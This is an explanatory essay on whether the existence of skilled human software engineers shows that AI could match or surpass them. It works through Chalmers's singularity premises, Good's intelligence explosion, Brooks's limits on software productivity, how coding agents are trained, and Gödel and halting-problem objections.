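# Does human skill at software engineering show that AI could surpass it?

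## The question and the terms it depends on

Software engineering is the work of building software and keeping it working as needs change. It includes deciding what to build, designing it, writing and testing the code, and repairing and changing it later. For most of the history of computing, only people did this work. In the 2020s, companies began to sell AI systems that write and repair code with little supervision. Some observers expect these systems or their successors to overtake human engineers, and others expect them to stall well short of that.

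One argument for the first view is that people are physical systems and can learn to build and maintain large software systems, so a physical system can learn the skill. Nobody has found a good reason to think that only a brain could learn it, or that human performance is the best possible. A machine could therefore learn software engineering too, and could become better at it than people.

The philosopher David Chalmers analysed the same reasoning for intelligence in general. He called its two main claims the equivalence premise (machines will match human ability) and the extension premise (machines that match human ability will lead to machines that exceed it). How much the argument shows about software depends on what "software engineering", "better" and "could" mean.

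### Writing a program and engineering software

In an invented but ordinary case, a town library wants visitors to book its meeting rooms online, and a programmer writes a working system in a weekend. It stores each booking as a room name, a date and a starting hour, because the programmer assumed that every booking lasts one hour.

In the second year the library allows ninety-minute bookings. The code assumes one-hour bookings in three places: the check for clashes, the calendar page and the monthly usage report. The programmer corrects only the first two, so the report undercounts for several months. Engineers call this a regression, meaning that a change has broken something that worked before. In the third year a second branch with its own Room 2 joins, so a room's name no longer identifies it. In the fourth year, after the original programmer has left, the hosting company retires the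 old version of the programming language. The new version returns the list of rooms in a different order, and the foyer screen, which shows the first five, drops the room that most visitors are looking for. In the fifth year the council orders the library to delete visitors' names after twelve months, but the head librarian wants long-run figures on repeat visitors. Code alone cannot settle that conflict, so somebody has to ask her what she uses the figures for and whether a count without names would do.

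Engineers at Google, in their book on the company's practices, describe software engineering as "programming integrated over time". By that definition, the weekend's work was programming and the five years' work was software engineering. They estimate that sensible life spans for code differ by a factor of about 100,000, from minutes to decades. The fourth-year fault is close to one of their examples. Many languages store collections in hash tables, which allow fast lookup, and their designers change the order in which items come out for reasons of security or speed. Relying on the current order is harmless in a script that will run once, but a mistake in code of unknown life span. The problem is made worse by Hyrum's Law, which the book also states: once software has enough users, each behaviour they can observe will have somebody depending on it, whether or not the software's makers promised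 it.

Time is only part of the difference. Large systems need many people, who have to coordinate and make high-stakes choices with poor information, such as whether to put off an upgrade that may cost more next year. An AI system that could do only the weekend's work, however well, would not match a human software engineer.

### Maintainable code

Maintainable code is code that a maintainer can later understand, correct and extend with reasonable effort and without breaking what already works. The international standard for software quality, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), lists maintainability separately from whether a product does what its users need. *Maintainability*, a guide to this family of standards, divides the property into parts, including modularity, the degree to which a change to one component leaves the others unaffected, and analysability, how well an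 engineer can work out what a change will affect. The library's system was weak in both respects because three components relied on the same assumption about the length of a booking, and nothing in the code showed the programmer that the third did.

O'Reilly's *What is maintainability?* describes two hypothetical systems that give the same output for every input, one with code that is easy to modify and the other with code that hardly anyone could understand. A test that compares outputs would score them equally. The difference appears only when somebody asks for a change, and nobody knows beforehand which change that will be. Google's engineers concede that they have no perfect way to tell code that "happens to work" from code that "is maintainable". Delaying upgrades also makes them harder. A project that has never had an upgrade contains more hidden assumptions, its staff have less practice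 at upgrading, and they face several years of changes at once. A fair test of AI-written code therefore has to follow it through a series of later changes.

The definition leaves open who the maintainer is. arc42, a project that collects definitions of software quality, quotes the 2023 standard as requiring that modification be effective and efficient for "the intended maintainers", and those could be machines. The blog essay *Does code quality still matter* (2026) argues that code quality matters to human programmers because of their cognitive limits, and that the advice in books and conference talks addresses human problems. Language models might need different habits, which they would have to learn from their own failures. If that is right, a human reviewer's dislike of a piece of code is weak evidence that an AI could not maintain it. The practical test for a machine maintainer would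 still be whether it can add the ninety-minute booking at reasonable cost and keep the usage report correct.

### What an existence proof establishes

An existence proof shows that something is possible by pointing to one actual case of it. It can be decisive but still give an engineer very little to work with. In the 1880s chemists established that bacteria on the roots of peas and beans turn nitrogen from the air into compounds that plants can use, at the temperature of ordinary soil. This settled that the conversion was possible, but not how people could do it, what it would cost or when they would succeed. Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch's process, which went into industrial use in 1913, relied on great heat and pressure and was nothing like the chemistry the bacteria use.

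Human engineers are an existence proof of this kind, because they show that some arrangement of matter can learn to build and maintain large software systems. Whether a digital computer can do the same is a separate question. The researchers who coined the term "artificial intelligence" conjectured in 1955 that every feature of intelligence can be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The linguist Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects that they never supported this conjecture, and she calls the assumption that learning and intelligence are computable unfounded. The existence of human engineers doesn't refute her objection, so the argument needs the further premise that a computer can either reproduce whatever in the brain matters for the skill or reach the same results by another route, as the ammonia factories did.

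An existence proof shows only that its own case is possible. A high jumper who clears two metres leaves open whether anyone could clear three, so the claim that machines could *surpass* engineers needs separate support. *Human ≠ AGI*, by the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2020), collects some. It quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who sees no prior reason to treat human cognitive efficiency as an upper bound and points to tasks that people do badly because of how their minds work, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers, which overloads working memory. The example has some bearing on software, though only by analogy, because a large codebase also contains far more than anyone can hold in mind. Yampolskiy makes the bolder claim that a truly general AI could learn anything that any agent can learn, but this follows from his definition of "general" and is not evidence that anyone can build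 such a system.

### What "human level" and "surpass" mean

"Human level" can mean the level of an intern, a typical professional or the best engineers. In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People at the company still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. A typical professional is a more demanding standard than an intern, but it is less precise than it sounds. Google's engineers observe that a developer who moves from startup to startup could have ten years' experience and almost none of maintaining anything for longer than a year or two. The best engineers are a higher standard still, since they are far better than the typical one.

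For large systems, the hardest comparison for AI is with an organisation. Google's book, written at a company with tens of thousands of engineers, counts as software engineering all the tools and processes that an organisation uses to build and maintain its code. An AI could outdo each of those engineers individually and still fall short of what they achieve together with their tests, reviews and records. Similarly, Yampolskiy thinks a combination of existing machine abilities would on average outperform any one person across all possible problems, but perhaps not humanity taken as a single agent. The existence proof covers organisations too, because they exist just as their members do. From here on, "human level" means the level of a typical professional who has experience of maintaining software and works with the usual tools, unless the text specifies the best individuals or organisations.

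"Surpass" is just as loose. It could mean producing better software than people do, or producing similar software faster, more cheaply or on a far larger scale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly divides superintelligence into three forms, in a scheme Yampolskiy summarises: speed (like a faster human), collective (like a group of humans) and quality (doing what humans cannot). Scale might take little extra work after the first success, because an operator can run many copies of a program.

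In this report, "surpass" on its own refers to quality, meaning software that serves its users better and stays easier to change. Speed, cost and scale can sometimes improve quality. For instance, an operator can have a cheap system attempt a repair a hundred times and keep the best attempt, provided the operator has a way to tell which one is best.

### How developers make coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, writes code, runs programs and acts on the results over many steps. Its developers first train a large neural network on an enormous quantity of human writing and code, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. In this way the model learns a great deal about how people write and discuss programs. The developers then apply reinforcement learning: they set the model tasks, score its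 attempts and strengthen the behaviour that scores well. For code, the score can come from running tests. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that improve through their own coding experience, describes several methods that adjust parameters using such feedback. Finally, the developers connect the model to software that lets it search a project, edit its files and run commands, so that it can use the results of a failed repair in its next attempt.

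Training on human text draws on what people have already done. Reinforcement learning doesn't depend on human solutions in this way, because a test rewards any working result, however little it resembles a person's. It does need results that can be scored. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* explains that programming and mathematics are natural targets for reinforcement learning because computers can easily verify a correct answer. Checkable tasks are those that can be scored quickly and automatically. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes.

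Software engineering contains both sorts of work. A test can confirm within seconds that the library's system accepts a ninety-minute booking. It takes five years to learn whether the code will still be easy to change in its fifth year, unless someone finds a good substitute for waiting. Zhou and colleagues point out that a passing test checks only selected behaviour. The test for ninety-minute bookings would have passed even though the monthly report was wrong.

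### Four conclusions

People who argue from human skill to machine skill may have any of four conclusions in mind:

1. Machines that surpass human software engineers are possible in principle: no law of nature rules them out.
2. People could build such machines, with knowledge and resources within their reach.
3. Present methods will produce them, which today means language models that developers train on human text and code and then improve by reinforcement learning.
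4. They will arrive soon, within some stated number of years.

If people will build such machines soon, then people can build them, and if people can build them, they are possible. The conclusion about present methods does not fit into that chain, because those methods might succeed only after decades of growth in computing power, and an early success might come from a method that nobody has yet tried. Evidence for one conclusion can be nearly worthless for another. A demonstration that language models have a weakness that cannot be fixed would refute the conclusion about present methods, but it would not affect the conclusions that such machines are possible and that people can build them. The existence of skilled human engineers bears most directly on whether such machines are possible and does not indicate when they might be built.

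In November 2026, public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America reported that the models were still weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. Results within OpenAI were also uneven. The company estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, but succeeded only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs its models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

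## The argument, premise by premise

The argument from human engineers to machine engineers has four premises:

1. People learn to build and maintain large software systems.
2. They do so by physical processes.
3. People can build processes with the same effect in another medium.
4. Nothing puts the upper limit of the skill at human performance.

The first three together imply that machines could match human engineers. The fourth turns "match" into "surpass".

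The conclusion depends on what "can build" means. If it means only that such a process could exist in silicon or some other material, the conclusion is that machine engineers are possible in principle. If it means that building them is within human knowledge and resources, the conclusion is that people could actually produce them, which is a much larger claim and needs its own evidence. None of the premises is about present methods or when such machines might be built.

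Hardly anyone disputes that people learn the skill. Anyone who denies that they learn it through physical processes must hold that something non-physical helps a programmer find out why the library's monthly report is wrong. An opponent who accepts that brains are physical can still say that the skill depends on living tissue, or that the process is too intricate for people ever to reproduce. Someone who expects machines to match human engineers but never surpass them has to dispute the claim that the upper limit is above human skill.

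### From Good to Chalmers

The statistician Irving John Good set out an early version of the reasoning in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

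That passage starts from a machine that is already far ahead of people. Good discussed how people might build one in a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had argued on British television in 1962 that a machine only as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because people can already produce human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that a machine with ordinary abilities would not be worth the money. But he claimed, without giving an argument, that if people could build one, it was "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

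Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tried to supply one. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His equivalence premise is that there will be AI, his extension premise is that AI will lead to AI+, and his amplification premise is that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". Defeaters include disasters, lack of interest, deliberate prevention and anything else that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

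Answering the question about software engineers does not require anything like the amplification premise. The philosopher Thorstad describes the full "singularity hypothesis" as the claim that artificial agents will improve at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than their makers, and he notes that this is ambitious. A machine could be a better software engineer than anyone alive without any of that happening.

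### Emulation and evolution

Chalmers's emulation argument for the equivalence premise runs as follows. The human brain is a machine. People will have the capacity to emulate it. If they emulate it, there will be AI. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI.

To emulate a brain, in his sense, is to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate pattern of behaviour. He calls the brain a machine because, like every other organ, it appears to consist of parts that act and interact according to laws. He expects people to succeed in emulating it because a close enough simulation of any machine's physics would reproduce what the machine does, and because scientists keep improving their simulations of living systems. He counts such an emulation as AI because he measures intelligence purely by behaviour, setting aside whether the emulation would be conscious or really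 understand anything. That is a sensible measure for software, since a correct usage report is equally useful to a library whatever went on inside the engineer.

Some critics replied that human intelligence depends on a body and a culture. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered that the builders can supply both, either by putting the system in a robot body among other intelligent systems or by simulating its surroundings too, which would take more resources. An emulated software engineer would certainly need some of this, since she would be of little use without a codebase to work on and someone to ask what the reports are for.

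The emulation argument makes a stronger case for possibility than for feasibility. *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), an overview of the replies to Chalmers, reports that the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky denies that anyone can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely. Chalmers responded by allowing centuries for the work. The argument also doesn't establish that the machine would be a computer. John Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose each argued that human thought exceeds what some class of machine can do, and Chalmers pointed out that an artificial system could in that case use whatever physical process the brain uses. This protects the premise that people can rebuild the process in another medium, but that medium might be nothing like the chips that run language models. The argument so far therefore doesn't answer Bender's complaint that nobody has shown intelligence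 to be computable.

Chalmers's shorter, evolutionary argument starts from the premise that evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically, without miracles. If evolution could do that, people can produce AI, so there will be AI unless something prevents it. Evolution works without intelligence or foresight, so people, who have some of both, should be able to get a comparable result much faster. An opponent can object that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated for anyone to repeat. In his later reply, Chalmers gave this argument only a supporting role, partly because of that complexity and partly because intelligent beings will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however rarely it evolves elsewhere.

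Besides emulation and artificial evolution, he considered writing the program by hand, which he doubted would work, and machine learning, which is how developers now make coding agents.

### A skill too recent for natural selection

The evolutionary argument needs adjusting for software. People have programmed electronic computers for less than a century, far too short a time for natural selection to have shaped the human brain for programming. Evolution gave people a general ability to learn, and they used it to learn programming from teachers, manuals and mistakes.

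Brain scans are consistent with this. Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, scanned 24 people while they read short Python programs and predicted the output, and 19 who did the same in ScratchJr, a picture-based language for young children. Participants saw some problems as code and others as ordinary sentences describing the same operations, so the researchers could separate the effort of reading code from the effort of working out the answer. Reading code strongly activated a network that also responds to demanding tasks in memory, logic and mathematics, while the brain's language regions responded weakly or not at all. They found no part of this general network that was specialised for code.

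*Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2020) found that people with an average of eleven years' programming experience understand code using some of the same brain regions that handle formal logic. In a later study, *Learning to program “recycles” preexisting frontoparietal population codes of logical algorithms*, researchers scanned 22 college students before and after a one-semester first course in Python. After the course, reading Python activated a network that the students already used for reasoning. Even before the course, that network carried information about loops (instructions to repeat a step) and conditionals (instructions to act only if something is true). One of the neuroscientists said in OneNeuro Initiative's *Researchers watched students’ brains as they learned to program* (2025) that by college age the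 brain "already has the neural foundations for programming".

People have no inborn organ for software, so a machine doesn't need one. This removes one possible objection to reproducing the skill in a machine, but it doesn't make that easy. The students began the course with at least eighteen years of experience and schooling, and with whatever abilities evolution had given them for planning, reasoning and dealing with other people. The scans also covered only short pieces of code that a person can read in about a minute. Nobody has scanned engineers throughout the five years of work it takes to look after a booking system. Much of that work, such as getting the head librarian to explain what she needs, may depend on abilities that evolution shaped over a very long time.

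### Why matching does not entail exceeding

A perfect copy of a painting is as good as the original, and more careful copying will not make it better. A method that produces human-level engineers could stop at human level in the same way. Chalmers's argument for the extension premise is meant to rule this out:

- If there is AI, it will come from an extendible method.
- If it comes from an extendible method, people will soon have the capacity to extend the method.
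- Extending the method will yield AI+.
- So, absent defeaters, if there is AI, there will soon be AI+.

An extendible method is one that people can easily improve so that it produces more intelligent systems. This definition makes the middle two steps almost automatically true, so the argument depends on the claim that AI will come from such a method.

Chalmers remarks that biological reproduction, the standard way of producing human-level intelligence, is not obviously extendible, since better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. This also completes Good's answer to Bowden. Reproduction does make brains cheaply, but it makes much the same brains every time, whereas the point of an artificial method is that engineers might improve it.

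Past a certain point, improving an emulation of an average brain only makes it more like that brain, just as improving a copy of a painting only makes it more like the original. This is awkward for Chalmers, because emulation is his main argument that machines can match people. He replies that emulations would help researchers find something better, since researchers could run them on faster hardware or in large groups, modify them, and learn from them how thinking works. He also expects that if AI is possible, some learning or evolutionary process can produce it, and people could then improve that process.

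Education is a useful test of the idea because it is how people currently produce software engineers. A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences parodied Good's argument by imagining a "superteacher" who teaches even better teachers, setting off a teaching explosion. Chalmers suspects the parody fails because ordinary training has no simple extension that yields a superteacher, and because brains have limited capacity. In *No Silver Bullet*, the computer scientist Frederick Brooks (1987) described a similar limit in software. He thought teaching sound methods could turn poor designs into good ones, but that no method produces the great designers who create great designs.

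Machine learning looks more promising, since developers can change the learning procedure, the training material and the size of the network. But some ways of extending it may stop working near human level. A model that only learned to predict human code might come to write like the better human programmers and improve no further. Reinforcement learning isn't tied to human examples, but it needs results that somebody can score, and maintainability is hard to score. Awret reports that the AI researcher Drew McDermott disputes that any of the methods Chalmers proposes can be extended. McDermott also makes the related objection that no method can be extended without limit, and Chalmers answers that the extension premise requires only a small, finite extension. That answer is right as far as it goes, because a method that already produces human-level engineers has to improve only a little to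 produce better ones.

### Is human skill near a limit?

Chalmers lists two ways to resist the extension premise. Perhaps humans are at a "limit point", either because nothing could be more intelligent or because no easy path leads from systems like us to better ones. Or perhaps better systems are possible, but the human capacity to create intelligence happens to stop exactly at the human level. He finds neither very plausible. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently arrived at or near the upper bound of intelligence.

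It would be even more surprising if human skill at software engineering were close to the best possible. Natural selection acted on eyesight and balance for hundreds of millions of years, so those might be close to as good as their materials allow, but it never acted on the ability to upgrade a database.

The task itself can also limit performance. No machine will beat a careful adult at noughts and crosses, because careful adults never lose. Some small software tasks are similar. For example, no engineer can improve on a function that sorts a list correctly and as fast as theory permits. Large systems clearly leave more room for skill, as the gap between human designers shows. Brooks cites studies in which the best designers produced structures that were faster, smaller, simpler and cleaner with less effort, and he puts the difference between great and average designers at close to tenfold.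 If human level means a typical professional, the best human designers already show that a higher level is possible. The argument needs further support only for the claim that machines could surpass the best designers.

### Programming as a self-amplifying ability

Chalmers also rebuilt his argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing. The new version needs only a "self-amplifying" capacity, in which any increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with that capacity. One of his candidates is programming ability. Let G be a system's programming ability and G′ the greatest programming ability it can give to a system it creates. Amplification starts if people can create a system that programs better than they do (G′ is greater than G for people) and if each later increase in G raises G′ by at least the same proportion.

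If the first such system is 10% better than its makers and every generation repeats the gain, programming ability reaches 1.1ⁿ times the human level after *n* generations and passes a hundred times that level in the forty-ninth. Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, ability levels off about 21% above the human level. There is then no explosion, but the machines still program better than people. Diminishing returns are therefore a strong objection to the amplification premise but a weak one to the claim that machines could surpass human engineers.

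Both calculations assume that first step of 10%, which a sceptic doubts. Programming ability also affects coding agents less directly than the formula suggests. Developers write a model's training code, but the model's skill comes from the training, which also requires computing power, suitable tasks and a way to score them. A better programmer does not automatically have more of these. To keep improving at software engineering as a whole, a system would also have to get better at deciding what to build, not only at programming. Chalmers calls the link between such abilities a substantive open question.

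### What brains lack

The best reason to expect room above even the best human engineers is that brains work under constraints that machines need not share. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lists cell count, energy, communication speed, signalling frequency, memory capacity, the reliability of components, and the rate at which information gets in and out. He concludes that human abilities are nowhere near a hard limit, and adds that the variation among people and between species points the same way, as do machines' successes in games and calculation. Some of his comparisons, which draw partly on Bostrom, are striking:

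| Constraint | Human brain | Artificial system |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling frequency | At most some hundreds of pulses a second | About 2 billion clock cycles a second |
| Communication speed | At most some hundreds of metres a second | 300 million metres a second, with light |
| Size | About 100 billion neurons, inside a skull | As large as a warehouse |
| Endurance | Tires in hours, degrades in decades | Need not do either |
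| Copying and editing | Very difficult | Much easier |

These figures describe components, so inferring better software from them takes care. A computer's clock may tick ten million times faster than a neuron fires, but we can't use that ratio to estimate how fast a machine engineer would work. In 1965, Good expected computers to have about a millionfold advantage in pulse rate, but he still thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel", because the brain does so much at once. He allowed that reliable components might reduce this need, since the brain seems to spend some of its activity guarding against its own errors.

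Good observed that a machine of his day could already store more statements than a person can learn in a lifetime, and that human memory is remarkable for its recall. Any laptop can hold the library's whole codebase. The failure in the second year happened because nobody thought of the monthly report while changing the length of a booking. A system with perfect storage could make the same mistake unless it retrieved the right fact when it was needed. But storage does allow a system to reread everything before each change, which a person would find unbearable.

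Copying is the advantage that depends least on comparing brains with chips. A human engineer takes more than twenty years to raise and train, and she cannot transfer all her skill to anyone else. The owner of a trained model can duplicate it exactly, so it has to learn a skill only once. Brooks complained that great designers are very rare and that companies do too little to find and develop them. A company with one AI that could design that well could run as many copies as it could afford. But the copies would share the original's blind spots, so having one copy review another's work would be less useful than having a different engineer review it.

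### One engineer, ten times faster and copied a hundred times

Chalmers argues that machines could far surpass people through speed and numbers, even if no machine thought better than a person. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years.

A hundred copies of a machine engineer as skilled as a typical professional, each running ten times faster, would nominally supply a thousand times the labour. A new booking and lending system for a group of libraries might take one human engineer a year: nine months of thinking and writing, one month of waiting for long test runs, and two months of waiting for librarians to try a version and report back. At ten times the speed, one machine engineer would cut the nine months to 0.9, but the three months of waiting would stay the same, so the job would take 3.9 months, about three times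 faster than the human. The copies could share only the 0.9 months of work, so even an unlimited number of them would need at least three months.

A machine that only wrote code would gain much less. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) recommended giving a third of a schedule to planning, a sixth to coding and half to testing. If coding took no time, five sixths of the schedule would remain.

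The copies avoid part of the problem described by Brooks's Law, which says that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". In Brooks's example, a job is planned to take three people four months, or twelve person-months. The work planned for the first month takes two, leaving nine person-months of work and two months to do it, so the manager adds two people. One of the experienced engineers spends the third month training them. At the end of that month, more than seven person-months of work remain for five people with one month left, and the product is as late as if nobody had joined. If the manager could instead add two copies of an experienced engineer, they would already know the project. The five engineers could then do ten person-months of work in the two months left, enough to finish the nine and leave one for redividing the work and extra testing.

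Coordination remains a problem. If every worker's part has to fit with every other worker's part, *n* workers have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to keep consistent, which is three pairs for three workers and 4,950 for a hundred. Engineers who both work and confer ten times faster still spend the same share of their time conferring. Copies might exchange information more directly than people can, which would help. A design that lets most pairs work without coordinating would help more. *The Mythical Man-Month* argues that the number of independent subtasks determines how many people can usefully work on a project. A library system may have twenty such subtasks, too few for a hundred workers.

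The spare copies could improve quality instead. One could reread every component before each change and find the monthly report's hidden assumption. Others could build rival designs and test them against changes the libraries might want later. But a hundred typical designers together do not produce what a great one does. Brooks noticed that the systems with devoted admirers, such as the operating system Unix, were designed by one person or a few people, while committees produced useful systems that excited nobody.

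The machine can't speed up the people it works for. Brooks divided the difficulties of software into accidents, which come from the tools of the day, and essence, which is inherent in the structure of interlocking concepts that the software embodies. That structure is complex, hard to visualise, always under pressure to change, and obliged to conform to arbitrary human institutions. Deciding what to build is the hardest part, because clients do not know what they want in enough detail, and he thought they could not specify a modern system fully and correctly before trying some versions of it. A fast machine can show the librarians ten prototypes in the time a person would take to make one, and their answers may be more useful as a result. But the librarians still need an afternoon to try them, and some faults appear only after months of use.

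Brooks used this distinction to predict in 1987 that no single development, including AI, would bring even a tenfold gain in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. He was thinking mostly of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. His argument is about tools that leave the essential work to human designers. A machine at human level would do much of that work itself, so the argument shows that the work is hard but not that only people can do it. Brooks did call the brain "powerful beyond imitation" in the same article, but this was a flourish in a passage about growing software the way living things grow, and he gave no reason for it.

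### When the thing to match is a firm

A critic can also object to the first premise. People do learn to build and maintain large software systems, but hardly anyone maintains a large one alone. On this view, the ability belongs to firms, so a machine would have to match a firm. The economist Robin Hanson made a related point about Chalmers's argument in general. As Awret summarises him, we should track the collective achievement of many minds rather than the ability of individual systems.

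This raises the standard, but the argument still follows if "firms" replaces "people" in the first premise. A firm consists of people, machines and documents, and cooperation adds nothing non-physical. A hundred copies of a good engineer would not be a firm, however. They would need ways to divide work, settle disputes and record what they did, which companies have worked out over decades. Carlsmith notes that non-human agents can form groups and use technology too. They could start with human practices and change the parts that suit human limitations. Some of a firm's work also depends on authority. Even a very skilled engineer, human or machine, isn't entitled to decide for the council how long the library may keep its visitors' names.

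Firms also help the argument, because a firm can build things that its best engineer never could. An arrangement of ordinary engineers can therefore surpass any single engineer, even the great designers who surpass the typical professional. There is no known example of anything that surpasses the best firms, so the claim that machines could do so has to rest on the constraints that firms inherit from their members. Carlsmith observes that human organisations do remain constrained by human abilities. One such constraint is staff turnover, which Brooks said was a disaster because software is so complex that each newcomer has a great deal to learn. A firm of machine engineers could keep the one that wrote the first version working on the system for as long as the system lasted.

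## Arguments that machines cannot get there

Critics of the argument from human engineers differ in how much they rule out. Some hold that no computer could do what a human mind does. Others accept that a suitable program might exist but think nobody could find it, either because minds are too complex to model or because learning from examples would take too long. Still others expect machines to surpass human engineers eventually, but not through language models.

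### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms, with rules that a machine could apply to derive theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system able to express basic arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. He showed how to construct, for any such system, an arithmetical sentence that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". If the system proved that sentence, it could also prove that it had done so, and would contradict itself. So a consistent system cannot prove the sentence, which is therefore true.

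The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that this separates minds from machines. A computer that proves theorems corresponds to some formal system. Lucas could construct the Gödel sentence for that system and see that it was true, although the computer could not prove it. He could do this for any computer proposed as a model of his mind, so he concluded that his mind was not a computer. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument and proposed that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

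The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* lists several standard objections to the argument. One is that the Gödel sentence is true only if the system is consistent, so Lucas would have to know that a program as complicated as a brain is consistent. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that Lucas might be a machine without being able to work out which one. Another objection uses the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas cannot assert it without contradicting himself, so people have the same kind of blind spot as machines.

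Even a sound version of the argument would apply to software engineering only if the work required the ability to recognise Gödel sentences, and it is hard to see why maintaining a booking system would. The argument also covers only machines that follow algorithms. These include language models, which run on ordinary computers, so present methods would fail if the argument were sound and engineering did need this ability. But Penrose accepts that the brain is a mechanism, so Chalmers's reply would still hold, and builders could use the same quantum processes as the brain in another kind of machine.

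### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Alan Turing proved a related result about programs in 1936. Suppose a program H takes any program and any input, and correctly reports whether the program would eventually stop on that input or run for ever. A programmer could then write a second program, D, that takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when run on its own text. D then runs for ever if H reports that the program would stop, and stops if H reports that it would run for ever.

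Suppose D runs on its own text. If H reports that D will stop, D runs forever, and if H reports that D will run forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

The mathematician Henry Rice extended this in 1953 to nearly every question about what programs do. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, suppose a checker could tell whether any given program always produces a correct monthly report for the library. To find out whether a program P stops on a given input, a programmer could write a new program that runs P on that input, ignores the result and then produces the report correctly. The new program always produces a correct report exactly when P stops. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

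Turing's and Rice's theorems rule out a single procedure that is right about every possible program, but they do not prevent a computer from finding the fault in the library's report. There is also no sign that people can be right about every program. For example, a short program could search through whole numbers and stop if it found positive *a*, *b* and *c* with *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for some *n* greater than 2. Proving that it never stops means proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians about 350 years. If human thinking follows an algorithm, the theorems apply to it too. If it does not, people may be exempt in principle, but they have never shown that they can do what the theorems rule out for algorithms.

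Engineers work around the problem by writing loops that obviously end, testing likely inputs and rejecting code they cannot follow. A machine can do all of these things. Some software is not supposed to stop. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, gives the example of a cash machine, which must always be ready for the next customer.

The programmer Winston Ewert used the halting problem to argue that people cannot build human-level AI in a 2023 book chapter, excerpted in Mind Matters' *Programmer*. People can tell whether many programs will stop, so Ewert treats the mind as having a partial halting detector, which is accurate but does not settle every case. He claims that getting such a detector requires using a more powerful one. If so, people could build only machines with weaker detectors than their own, and those machines could not build better ones.

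Ewert's principle is false as stated. Suppose a detector is never wrong but sometimes reports "don't know". Suppose also that the program D is written as before, with this detector in place of H, and that D runs for ever whenever the detector reports "don't know". The detector cannot report that D stops when run on its own text, because D would then run for ever. It cannot report that D runs for ever, because D would then stop. It must therefore report "don't know", so D does run for ever. A simple program can add this fact to the detector, producing a slightly more powerful detector that did not come from a more powerful one, which the principle forbids. The improvement covers only one program of no practical interest, so it doesn't make anybody a better engineer.

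Ewert accepts that the same principle means natural selection could not have produced the human mind, and he concludes that the mind has a transcendent origin. His argument therefore appeals mainly to people who already doubt that physical processes produced engineers. If it were sound, people could not build machines as capable as themselves, although a being with a more powerful detector still could.

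Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, thinks that showing cognition isn't computable would require a proof like Turing's, one that derives a contradiction from the assumption that it is. No such proof has won general acceptance. He notes that one would be hard to produce because cognition is an informal notion, and mathematicians can prove things only about precise ones. But the lack of a disproof doesn't answer Bender's complaint that nobody has shown intelligence to be computable. Rapaport proposes taking abilities one at a time, such as using language or reasoning, and seeing whether a program can reproduce each.

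### Dreyfus and unwritten knowledge

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human thought depends on largely unconscious knowledge and on grasping a whole situation at once, and that computational methods could not capture either. An experienced engineer may be drawing on such knowledge when she feels uneasy about a design long before she can say what is wrong with it.

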